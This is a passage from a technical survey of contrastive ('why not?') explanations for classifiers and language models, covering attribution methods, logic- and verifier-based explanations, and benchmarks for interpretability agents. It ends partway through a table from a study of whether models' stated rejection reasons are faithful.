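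If nobody has labelled any attributes, the generative model can supply some. Luss and colleagues trained one on photographs of skin lesions, with individual numbers that each controlled a visible property, such as size, roundness or darkness. The explanation for one melanoma was that the classifier would have classified it as an ordinary mole if it were rounder. This matches what doctors look for, since melanomas tend to grow asymmetrically.

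In two online surveys with 100 participants each, people rated pertinent negatives as slightly more useful than pertinent positives or heat maps showing important parts of the face. But the pertinent negatives came with a written list of changes, while the other explanations required people to interpret highlighted regions, so part of the advantage may come from the written list.

### Scores for the difference between two classes

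Feature attributions usually explain the score of one class, and a feature that supports that class may support the foil just as much. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found an example in photographs containing both zebras and elephants. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a class's score backwards through the network to the pixels. The heat maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were almost identical, and each highlighted both animals. Gu and colleagues argue that this happens because only active neurons can receive a share of the score, and the same neurons are active whichever class the user asks about.

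It doesn't follow that attributions can never be contrastive. The simplest remedy is to subtract the foil's scores from those of the predicted class:

φᵢ(P rather than Q) = φᵢ(P) − φᵢ(Q)

For a linear method, such as Shapley values, this equals the attribution for the difference between the two outputs. The table shows the result for the zebra picture, with "horse" as the foil and a baseline picture that has none of the three features.

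| Feature | Shapley value for "zebra" | Shapley value for "horse" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| four-legged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Having four legs supports both classes equally, so it cancels out and the stripes account for the entire difference. This is correct and fits Lipton's proposal that an explanation should cite something with no counterpart in the case of the foil.

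The same baseline also gives a misleading answer to the reverse question. For a picture of a horse, "why horse rather than zebra?" gives a difference of 1 for four legs and 0 for stripes, even though zebras have four legs too. The missing stripes get no credit because neither the horse nor the baseline has stripes. A baseline with all three features would give all the credit to the missing stripes. Contrastive scores therefore need a baseline that has the features whose absence might matter.

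With many classes, a user may want to compare the prediction with all the plausible alternatives at once. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, retested a method that does this by subtracting a weighted average:

φᵢ(P, weighted) = φᵢ(P) − Σ αₛ φᵢ(s)

The sum runs over every class s other than P. The weight αₛ is the probability of s divided by the total probability of these classes, so more probable classes get larger weights. If the network gives "zebra" 60%, "horse" 30% and "donkey" 10%, and P is "zebra", the weights for horse and donkey are 0.75 and 0.25.

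This isn't an arbitrary formula. A network first computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If φ is the gradient of a raw score, the gradient of the probability p of class P is

p(1 − p) × φᵢ(P, weighted)

so the contrastive explanation is what a user gets, up to a scaling factor, by asking what affects the probability of a class instead of its raw score. Raising every class's raw score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why shared evidence drops out.

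Eriksson and colleagues tested the formula on a network that recognises bird species, using pictures for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They used Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map by weighting the network's last set of feature maps according to their gradients. They blurred everything except the features that the map marked as supporting a class, then measured that class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes.

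| Class to support | No blurring | Features from ordinary Grad-CAM | Features from weighted Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely species | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Second most likely species | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The bottom row is more striking. The features that the weighted map selected for the second species were enough to put it well ahead of the first on average, while those the ordinary map selected left it behind. The weighted maps therefore identify parts of the picture that matter for choosing between the two species.

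Eriksson and colleagues point out that the test favours the weighted method, because the test measures probability and the weighted method explains probability. When the second species had a probability below 10%, both methods gave the first species nearly the same share (0.981 for ordinary and 0.979 for weighted). The researchers suggest that the unlikely alternatives then largely cancel each other out, leaving the ordinary map. Most of the Grad-CAM maps made no sense for vision transformers, which are networks that process a picture as a set of patches.

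Gu and colleagues had more mixed results with their own contrastive method, which subtracts a heat map for "everything except zebra" from the map for "zebra" and sets negative values to zero. This separated the zebras from the elephants. To test the method on 50,000 photographs, they covered the highest-scoring spot with a small patch and measured how far the score of the correct class fell.

| Method | Average fall, AlexNet | Average fall, VGG16 |
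|---|---|---|
| Random spot | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive relevance propagation | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

On VGG16, a standard image classifier, the contrastive version hardly improved on the ordinary one and did worse than guided backpropagation, an older method that isn't contrastive. However, the test only measures whether a spot matters to one class. A spot that matters to both classes could still score well, so this isn't a very good test of contrast.

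The user can also name a foil directly. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) makes the heat map from the gradient of the loss that the network would have if the foil were the correct label. When the network is almost certain of its prediction, this gradient is nearly the gradient of the predicted class's raw score minus the foil's. For an image of a spoonbill, a wading bird, the map for "why not flamingo?" highlights the neck, which is longer and more curved in flamingos.

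Naming the foil helps only if the foil is reasonable. Prabhushankar and colleagues took a picture of a bull mastiff and made maps contrasting that class with each of the 999 other classes in a large image dataset. Most of the maps highlighted the dog's face in the same way, whether the foil was a golf ball or a minibus. When the foil was the boxer, a similar breed, the map highlighted the snout. Their evidence consists of examples like these, and they did not measure how often the highlighted region is the right one.

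Contrastive scores are a good counterexample to the claim that attributions only explain why a class was predicted. But they still have the other limits of attributions. The difference between two class scores is also a function of the input, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to it too.

### The regions of a ReLU network

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* describes a way to work out exactly where the foil becomes the output in networks built from linear layers and ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive or zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off.

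If nobody switches a unit on or off, the whole network is a linear function. The inputs that produce a given pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides, and each side is a linear inequality such as "income is at most £30,000". To answer "why not Q?", the algorithm does the following:

1. Run the network on the input and record which units are on. This gives the inequalities for the region around the input.
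2. Add the condition that Q scores higher than every other class. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to check whether any point in the region satisfies all the inequalities.
3. If such a point exists, report the difference between the two linear scores at the user's input.
4. If not, switch one unit in the pattern and check the new region in the same way. Try every pattern that differs in one unit, then every pattern that differs in two, and so on.
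5. When a region allows Q, report the inequalities that separate it from the original region.

A small loan model with one ReLU unit shows how this works. The unit outputs max(income − 30, 0), with income in thousands of pounds. The score for "approve" is the unit's output, and the score for "decline" is always 10, so the model approves anyone earning more than £40,000.

For an applicant earning £35,000, the unit is on. The region includes every income above £30,000, and some of those incomes lead to approval. The algorithm stops at step 3 and reports that "decline" is ahead by 10 − 5 = 5. Since "approve" gains one point for each extra £1,000, the applicant is £5,000 short. The user can rely on this contrastive attribution within the region because the model is linear there.

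For an applicant on £20,000, the unit is off and "approve" scores 0 throughout the region. Switching the unit on gives the region above £30,000, where approval is possible. The algorithm then reports that the applicant's income is not above £30,000, which is the inequality that separates the two regions. This is true but misleading, because someone on £35,000 would also be declined. A useful answer would add the condition for approval inside the new region, which the algorithm has already used in its check.

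The algorithm also defines the "nearest" region by how few units switch, rather than by how little the input changes. A region that differs in one unit could require a much larger rise in income than a region that differs in three. Finding the smallest change would require a search that measures distance in the input itself, and proving that a set of conditions is minimal takes further work.

The search can be slow. A network with 100 units has 100 patterns that differ from the original in one unit, 4,950 that differ in two and 161,700 that differ in three. In the worst case the algorithm has to check all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. According to the paper, the search should stop much earlier in practice, but the paper supports the method with theory rather than experiments or user tests.

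The answers are also hard to read unless the network is small. Each inequality can involve every input, so for a photograph it would be a weighted sum of thousands of pixels. Listing the corners of a region would show the range of each input, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The brain-haemorrhage network has 20 inputs, and even a box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners. The method is therefore best suited to small networks with a few meaningful inputs.

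### When the smallest change is only noise

An exact answer can still be meaningless. An adversarial example is an input with a change, often too small for people to notice, that makes a network give a different output. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the search for an adversarial example is the same as the search for a counterfactual explanation. Both look for the input x′ that solves

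minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

Here f is the classifier, y is its original output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. In a loan model, the solution might be that an applicant on £30,000 would have been approved on £45,000. In an image classifier, it might be a faint pattern of coloured dots. Both correctly describe what changes the output, but only the loan example explains anything to the applicant or the user.

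Browne and Swift conclude that adversarial examples differ from explanations in what is changed. People know what income means, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to them. Browne and Swift reject two other replies. The first is that adversarial examples come from a bad choice of distance, which spreads tiny changes over many pixels. But other researchers have found that changing a single, visible pixel is often enough to change a network's output, and this is no more informative. The second is that adversarial pictures don't represent possible situations, but photographs of printed adversarial pictures have also fooled the networks.

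This is a serious objection to pertinent negatives made of pixels. Allowing only a few additions doesn't rule out the one-pixel case, and an autoencoder may not detect such a small change. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is closely related to adversarial attacks. Sentences such as "it does not have black wings" avoid the problem because their terms already have meanings, but Hendricks and colleagues generate such sentences without testing the classifier.

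Attribute functions partly answer the objection by describing a change in words such as "makeup", and the generative model makes meaningless specks less likely. But the search changes the whole picture, and the 11 attributes describe only some of the changes. The new class could depend on one they miss, such as a shadow or a background detail. The attribute detectors are also neural networks, like the classifier, so a small change could cause errors in both. Editing only the makeup in the original picture and running the classifier again would test directly whether makeup changes the prediction.

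*CDeepEx* (Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues) uses a generative model without named attributes and lets the user choose the foil. The method first finds the numbers z₀ for which the model best reproduces the user's picture. It then looks for the numbers z closest to z₀ that make the predicted class and the foil equally likely, and every other class less likely. The explanation is the difference between the pictures generated from z₀ and z, with colours showing what to add and what to remove. For a handwritten 4, the answer to "why not 9?" is that the gap at the top isn't closed.

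Without the condition about other classes, the search often found pictures of digits for which the two classes were equally likely but a third was more likely still. The explanation then showed features of a digit that was not part of the question. Feghahati and colleagues also tried subtracting one class's ordinary attributions from the other's, testing 400 different weights for the foil and averaging the maps that moved the probabilities in the right direction. They judged the results much less clear than those from their own method, although they based this on looking at examples.

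A generative model might draw a typical picture of the foil whatever the classifier does. To test this, Feghahati and colleagues trained a digit classifier without any 8s, then gradually added 8s to the training data until its accuracy on them rose from 0% to 30%, 60% and finally 99%. They kept the same generative model throughout. The answers to "why not 8?" looked more like real 8s as the classifier improved, so they did depend on the classifier.

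In another test, the researchers put a small grey square in the corner of every 8 in the training data. The resulting classifier recognised only 5% of normal 8s, and it classified 77% of other digits as 8s when the square was added to them. For the question "why not 8?", their method showed a square in the corner, while the three other methods they tried did not. This is strong evidence because the researchers knew the right answer, having planted the fault themselves.

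Feghahati and colleagues also found a fault that they hadn't planted. A classifier for hair colour and sex was 95% accurate on celebrity photographs, but the explanations for "why not blonde?" concentrated on the eyes. When the researchers lightened the eyes in a picture of a dark-haired woman, the probability of "blonde" rose, though in the example they plotted it rose by only a few percentage points and "dark-haired" stayed above 90%. The classifier used eye colour, but the test doesn't show that it ignored hair.

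Generative models therefore make changes much more likely to mean something to a person, but they also limit which changes the search can find. If a model has never learned to draw a grey square, the search can't show that the classifier depends on one. Traces of the model's training data can also appear in the explanations, as a faint oval did when Feghahati and colleagues used a model trained on faces in oval frames. They warn that even a sensible explanation shows only one way to change the output, and that the classifier may have other faults the explanation doesn't show.

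## Exact why-not explanations from logic

Each search for a changed input in the previous section finds one way to alter the output, and the user can't tell whether there are others. If the classifier can be written as a logical formula, the user can instead apply a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. With a solver, the user can list every minimal set of features that could change the output and prove that certain feature values guarantee the output, whereas a learned explainer can only estimate these things.

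### Sets that guarantee the output and sets that can change it

Suppose a classifier f gives an input v the class c. An abductive explanation is a minimal set A of features whose values guarantee that class:

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in A, then f(x) = c

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set C of features that can change the class if their values change:

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and f(x) ≠ c

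A set is minimal if removing any feature from it means the condition no longer holds. A minimal set isn't always the smallest, since another set with fewer features may also meet the condition. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) treats abductive explanations as answers to "why this class?" and contrastive explanations as answers to "why not another?".

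For the zebra picture, removing either the stripes or the four legs changes the output, but removing the grass doesn't. The contrastive sets are therefore {striped} and {four-legged}. Changing the stripes and the grass together also changes the output, but that set isn't minimal. The only abductive set is {striped, four-legged}, because this classifier labels any animal with both features a zebra. Unlike pertinent negatives, contrastive sets can include features that must be removed to change the output.

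For the wrong candidate g4, "striped OR four-legged", the sets are reversed. Either feature alone guarantees a "yes", so the abductive sets are {striped} and {four-legged}, and the only contrastive set is {striped, four-legged}. These explanations differ between AND and OR on a picture where the Shapley scores with the all-"no" baseline were the same for both.

### Why each kind determines the other

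A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations of an input are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. In the zebra example, a set that hits both {striped} and {four-legged} must contain both features, which gives the abductive set. Either feature alone hits {striped, four-legged}, which gives the two contrastive sets.

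Suppose fixing the features in A guarantees the output, and changing those in a contrastive set C can alter it. If A and C had no feature in common, changing C could alter the output while A stayed fixed, which contradicts the guarantee. So A must hit every contrastive set. Conversely, if A hits every contrastive set, the features outside A don't contain a whole contrastive set, so changing them can't alter the output, and A guarantees it. The minimal sets that guarantee the output are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets. By the same reasoning, the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sets that guarantee the output.

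Ignatiev and colleagues derive the result from Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis. They combine the statements "feature i has the value vᵢ" with "the output is not c", which together form a contradiction. An abductive explanation is a minimal group of feature statements that still contradicts "the output is not c", and a contrastive explanation is a minimal group of feature statements whose removal ends the contradiction.

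The theorem also yields an algorithm that lists both kinds:

1. Propose a minimal set of features that hits every contrastive set found so far and doesn't contain an abductive set already found. If there is none, stop.
2. Ask the solver for an input that has the original values for the proposed features but a different output.
3. If no such input exists, the proposed set is an abductive explanation.
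4. If one exists, restore its other features to their original values one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the output different. The features that still differ form a contrastive explanation.
5. Return to step 1.

The table shows a possible run on the zebra picture.

| Round | Proposed set | Input from the solver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | a plain snake, no grass | contrastive: {striped} |
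| 2 | {striped} | a striped snake, no grass | contrastive: {four-legged} |
| 3 | {striped, four-legged} | none | abductive: {striped, four-legged} |

In the first round, restoring the grass and then the four legs leaves the output at "no", but restoring the stripes would change it to "yes", so only the stripes remain. After the third round, nothing is left to propose, so the user knows the list is complete.

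The theorem applies to the question "why not any other class?", not to a named foil. With the three-class classifier from the previous section, {striped} is the only minimal set of features whose change turns the output for the zebra picture into "horse". Its hitting set, also {striped}, guarantees only that the output isn't "horse", not that it is "zebra", since a striped snake is "other". To find a contrastive set for a named foil, Ignatiev and colleagues let every feature vary, require the foil as the output, and then fix features at their original values one by one, skipping any that would make the foil impossible.

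### What the computation costs

Contrastive explanations are easy to compute for a decision tree. Reaching a leaf with a different class requires changing the features that fail tests on the path to it. This gives one set of features for each such leaf, and the contrastive explanations are the sets that don't contain another. There are therefore at most as many explanations as leaves.

A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the class. It looks no more complicated than a tree, but explaining it can be much harder. Consider this list:

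- if NOT a AND NOT b, decline
- if a AND NOT c, decline
- otherwise, approve

The list approves an applicant exactly when "(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c)" is true. A longer formula of this type can be turned into a list in the same way, with one rule for each bracket. A declined applicant who asks whether any change would lead to approval is asking whether the formula can be true. With three conditions per rule, this question is NP-complete. A proposed change is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm guaranteed to find one that works in polynomial time.

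With a general-purpose solver, the running time also depends on the number of queries. Ignatiev and colleagues report that the number needed to find one contrastive explanation grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while known algorithms for finding one abductive explanation need a number that grows at least linearly. Listing all the abductive explanations also requires going through the contrastive ones, and the two lists can differ greatly in length. For example, ten contrastive explanations of two features each, with no feature in common, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal hitting sets, each of which is an abductive explanation.

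Complete lists of explanations were feasible to compute for classifiers of moderate size. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for every input in six datasets, using classifiers that add up the outputs of 50 shallow decision trees per class. This took an average of 0.1 to 17 seconds per input, depending on the dataset. The slowest dataset concerned German credit applicants, who had on average 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations each. That is more than anyone would want to read, so a complete list still needs some method of selection. Contrastive explanations were usually shorter than abductive ones, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features across the datasets.

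A long list can help find faults. Ignatiev and colleagues trained another classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from ones generated by a neural network. For one real 6, they found many contrastive sets that were each a single pixel near the edge of the picture. The generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier had learned to rely on this defect.

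### Contrasting two formulas

A contrastive set names the features to change, but not what the two classes have in common. *Why this and not that?* adds this information. Let S describe the input, and let φ and ψ be formulas that are true of exactly the inputs in the predicted class and the foil. One version of the framework looks for three formulas, θ, θ′ and χ, such that

- S implies θ AND χ, which implies φ AND NOT ψ
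- θ′ AND χ can be true, and implies ψ AND NOT φ

The shared formula χ gives the context, θ gives the reason for the predicted class, and θ′ gives what would have led to the foil. The total length of the three formulas must be as small as possible, and ties are broken in favor of the longest χ.

For "why zebra rather than horse?", the answer is θ = striped, θ′ = not striped and χ = four-legged. That is, the animal has four legs, as a horse does, but it has stripes and a horse doesn't. The answer omits grass because neither class depends on it. A second version requires θ AND χ to describe the whole input, so its χ would be "four-legged AND grass". That version finds the smallest change to the input, while the first compares the shortest reasons.

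The two versions can give different answers. In an example from the paper, a classifier labels any bird with a pouch under its beak a pelican. It labels a bird a seagull if it is small, has no pouch, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. Given a large white pelican with webbed feet, the smallest change that makes it a seagull is to remove the pouch and make it small. But the first version also adds a grey wing, because "grey wing" is a shorter reason than "white body and webbed feet". The second version is therefore better for a user who wants to know what to change.

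One case study uses a decision tree that sorts irises into species by their measurements. The researchers asked why the tree had classified a flower as versicolor rather than virginica. In the answer from the first version, χ is that the petals are between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long, θ is that they are at most 1.65 cm wide, and θ′ is that they are wider. So the flower would have been a virginica with wider petals. (The paper's discussion mentions longer petals instead, but the formulas in its results change the width.)

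This extra information makes the problem harder. Deciding whether an answer of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for several versions of the problem, including simplified forms of the two above. Even checking a proposed answer can be hard, unlike for an NP-complete problem, because it requires showing that the implications hold for every possible input. The researchers tested their program only on decision trees with a depth of three or four, which are much simpler than neural networks.

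### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network with ReLU units can also be written as a formula, but the formula has to cover the cases where each unit is on or off. Researchers usually make the problem easier by limiting how much features can change. In the definition of an abductive explanation, "every input" then becomes "every input in which no feature differs from its value in v by more than ε", which weakens the guarantee. If a bank's model would make the same decision whenever an applicant's income and other figures changed by at most ε, the empty set would be a valid explanation, and the applicant would learn only that such changes make no difference.

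The standard method starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. A verifier, a solver specialised for neural networks, checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the output. A handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so this takes 784 checks, each of which may be slow.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the checks by merging neurons that behave similarly. For each class, the smaller network produces a range of scores that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the proof also holds for the original network. If not, the method looks for a counterexample and runs the original network on it. If it is also a counterexample for the original network, the feature has to stay in the explanation.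 Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

For an MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, this reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds. For a small convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, it fell from about six and a half hours to just under three. Anchors, which finds its rules by sampling rather than proof, took about a second or less per picture, but its explanations guaranteed the output within the allowed range for only 25% of the digits and 17% of the traffic signs.

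*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) extends the approach to much larger networks by allowing the verifier to time out. The method sorts features into three groups: those proved unnecessary, those for which it found a change that alters the output, and those it couldn't decide in the time allowed. It also saves time by starting each search for a counterexample from the result of the last one. The table shows average results for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

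| ReLU units | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation, out of 784 | Undecided pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | not reported | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | not reported | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes |

The computation in the last row is impressive, but the explanation is less so, because it includes more than half of the picture and the verifier couldn't decide about most of those pixels. The average also covers only three pictures, and the two larger networks had special training that makes their robustness easier to prove. Still, computing explanations under the older definition, which groups undecided pixels with necessary ones, took about four hours on the same pictures and didn't show any pixel to be necessary. On colour photographs, with the largest network, it took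 over seven hours, compared with less than two under the new definition.

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) drop the limit on how far features can move. They speed up the proof by fixing some or all of the ReLU units in the state they have for the user's input. The proof then covers only inputs that leave those units in the same state, so the explanation includes that condition. They tested the method on networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons, with a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. Without fixing or guiding the units, the solver never finished on heart-attack networks deeper than four layers. Fixing every unit worked best on medical data and traffic signs, but the solver still ran out of time on some of the deeper networks for digits and photographs.

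Their explanations are formulas that can relate several features, such as an inequality between two medical measurements, so exact methods can produce functions as well as sets of features. In tests on heart-attack networks, the explanations found with every unit fixed covered every input covered by those the solver found without fixing any. However, the formulas can take up megabytes, and even when they are proven correct, people need plots or examples to understand them.

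### A network that selects its own sufficient features

If proofs are too slow, a network can learn to produce the sets itself. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network with two outputs, a class and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features with a score of at least 0.5 form the explanation, which they call a sufficient reason. During training, the network processes each input a second time with those features unchanged and the others replaced. The total loss is

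L = L(prediction) + λ L(faithfulness) + ξ L(size)

The first term penalises wrong classes. The second penalises a change in the prediction when the other features are replaced, and the third penalises high feature scores, which keeps the explanation short. Without the third term, the network could select every feature and always be faithful. The constants λ and ξ balance the three terms.

The meaning of "sufficient" depends on what replaces the other features. The replacements can be fixed values, such as black pixels, or random ones. For a stricter test, the training procedure searches for small changes to the other features that would most alter the prediction. The table shows the results of this stricter training on three image datasets.

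| Dataset | Share of the picture selected | Explanations that passed the test | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

This is by far the fastest of these methods, taking less than a thousandth of a second per explanation. But nearly one in five explanations for ImageNet failed the test, and passing isn't proof, because a search for a harmful change can miss one. Anchors passed this kind of search on 97.5% of MNIST digits, but the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* confirmed only 25%. The two studies used different networks and settings, so the difference may not be due entirely to the test.

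The training changes the classifier, as it does with the language models trained to explain themselves. To explain a finished model, one could instead train a separate network to propose sets, then check each set with a verifier. Each check takes one query rather than one per pixel, although the query wouldn't show that the set is minimal.

### What a set of features leaves undecided

Knowing which features matter for a prediction doesn't determine the classifier's rule. Suppose a classifier outputs "zebra" if an animal has both stripes and four legs, or neither. For the zebra picture, its contrastive and abductive sets are the same as for "striped AND four-legged", because removing either feature alone changes the output and keeping both guarantees it. The two rules differ on animals with neither feature, such as goldfish, which only this classifier labels "zebra".

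Of the 128 yes/no functions that return "yes" on the picture, 16 have exactly these explanations. The sets rule out g2, g3 and g4, the three wrong candidates in the original example, but they can't confirm that g1 is right. Explanations for other inputs would narrow the choice further.

An exact test of a named function g requires a solver query that includes g. The solver can search for an input where g returns "yes" but the classifier doesn't output "zebra", and for one where g returns "no" but the classifier outputs "zebra". If g is "striped", the first search finds a striped snake. If g is "striped AND four-legged AND grass", the first search finds nothing, but the second finds a zebra without grass. If the solver proves that neither kind of input exists, g matches the classifier on every input. Each mismatch is evidence for a function-level why-not explanation.

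This works only if g is a formula over the classifier's own inputs. "Income is below £20,000" usually is, but an image classifier's inputs are pixels, and no simple formula over pixels defines "striped". The proof could include a second neural network that detects stripes, but the result would then be about whatever that network labels as striped, including its mistakes. The solver would also search all possible arrangements of pixels, most of which look like noise, so its counterexample might not be a picture of anything.

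## Checking whether the rejections are right

A solver can prove that a candidate function fails, but a learned explainer only gives a verdict, so we need to measure how often its verdicts are right. The share of correct verdicts is a misleading score when most candidates fail. Suppose the library has 50 candidates for each input and only one accounts for the output. An explainer that rejects every candidate is 98% accurate, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish the candidate that works from the ones that fail.

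A better explainer might accept 90% of the right functions and 5% of the wrong ones. For each input, it accepts an average of 0.9 right functions and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 94.9%, which is lower than the score for rejecting everything. Two other measures describe it better:

precision = right functions accepted / all functions accepted = 0.9 / 3.35 ≈ 27%

recall = right functions accepted / all right functions = 0.9 / 1 = 90%

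So almost three in four of the functions it accepts are wrong. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it would have to accept only about 0.2% of the wrong functions, instead of the 5% it accepts now.

About 99.8% of its rejections are correct, but rejecting functions at random would be correct 98% of the time. The share of hard negatives it rejects is a more useful measure, since easy ones like "grass" can make up most of a library.

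A rejection is easy to check if the explainer supplies a mismatched input as evidence. Acceptances can't be checked this way, so checking many of them requires test cases with known answers.

### Functions planted in advance

Nobody knows the right function for an ordinary network, so researchers build test cases with rules they have chosen themselves. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 of these. Some do arithmetic, some rearrange letters, and some respond to the meanings of words. One returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" if the country is in South America. A language model picks inputs, receives the outputs and writes a description of the function. For functions that work on numbers or strings of letters, it also writes code.

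Schwettmann and colleagues ran the code on test inputs and compared its outputs with the true ones. To score a description, they had a second model read it and pick the matching example from three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4 did best of the four models they tried, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

Its results for strings depended heavily on the test. GPT-4 succeeded on 82% of these functions when the second model picked from three examples, but on only 23% when its code had to give the exact outputs. The two wrong examples came from other functions chosen at random, so a vague description could often pass. An explainer can look good for the same reason if the candidates it has to reject are easy to rule out.

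GPT-4 also tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds only to, say, spiders. On functions that detect a concept, giving it ten starting words, including two related to the concept, raised its success rate from 56% to 89%.

Later agents test their own hypotheses more systematically. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called HyVE on 84 small networks trained to follow known programs. HyVE examines one component of a network, forms a hypothesis about what the component does, and intervenes on the component to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, making at most three attempts in total.

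With the best language model for each task, HyVE chose the right one of five role labels for 79% of components and described the whole network's task correctly 83% of the time. For comparison, always answering "mapper" would label 44% of components correctly, because that label applies to 72 of the 163.

Testing hypotheses was harder than proposing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Removing the testing stage lowered the accuracy of task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

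Success on planted functions also doesn't guarantee success on an ordinary network. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best task descriptions for the planted programs. But when Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Gemini described only one correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight. Gemini often mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it.

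*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a larger set of candidates, 131,072 internal features of a language model. Each agent had to find the feature that best matched a concept, using test sentences it wrote itself. Some rejections were very good. For example, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that scored 33 on sentences about cats, then tried the phrase "Copycat killer", which scored 44. It correctly concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and rejected it.

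Other agents ran a suitable test but misread the result. GLM-5.2, for example, was looking for a feature that responds to clinical symptoms. The feature it chose scored 70 on a medical history with no symptoms, and the agent dismissed this as negligible. An explainer's evidence therefore needs to be checked separately from its verdict.

Explanations published by experts can be an unreliable answer key. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to reproduce six published analyses. It did fairly well, but for at least one analysis, Claude could list the network's components and their roles from memory. The experts could also be wrong. They had labelled one component as attending to the previous word, but that word got the most attention only 42% of the time in a sample of 150 texts.

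Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the results of the agent's experiments to see whether the agent relied on them. Its accuracy barely fell until more than 70% of the data was scrambled. Either Claude remembered the answers or it could still make out the pattern. Newly planted functions avoid this ambiguity because Claude has no answers to remember.

### Adding the fact that a model says is missing

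Interventions can also test the reasons a model gives for its own choices. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied class-level why-not explanations from six language models. The candidates here are rival answers to a question, not functions. Each model reads a question and a short profile of each possible answer, and picks one. It then names an answer it ruled out and says what that answer's profile lacks.

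The simplest check is whether the fact is really missing from the profile. For about 32% of the specific reasons, it was there. If the fact is missing, Rastogi adds it and asks the question again.

Llama-3.1-8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying the director died in 2010. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. The sentence came from another film's profile and was false, but that doesn't matter here, because the model had rejected the film only for the missing information.

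Adding any sentence might affect the model's choice, so Rastogi also tried an unrelated sentence of about the same length. In this example, the sentence was about a season of Chilean football, and the model's choice didn't change. Nor did it change when Rastogi added each sentence to the profile of an answer that had never appeared in the model's output.

The full experiment has three parts. Part A has 387 cases from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with four possible answers per question. Part B has 314 cases from three other models, also with four answers. Part C has 563 cases from the same models as part A, but with six answers. The table compares two edits at a time. The first number is how many cases there were in which only the first edit made the model choose the edited answer, and the second is how many there were in which only the second edit did. The p-values are corrected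 for twelve comparisons.

| Edits compared | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or unrelated sentence, at the ruled-out answer | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 to 6 (p = 1) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) |
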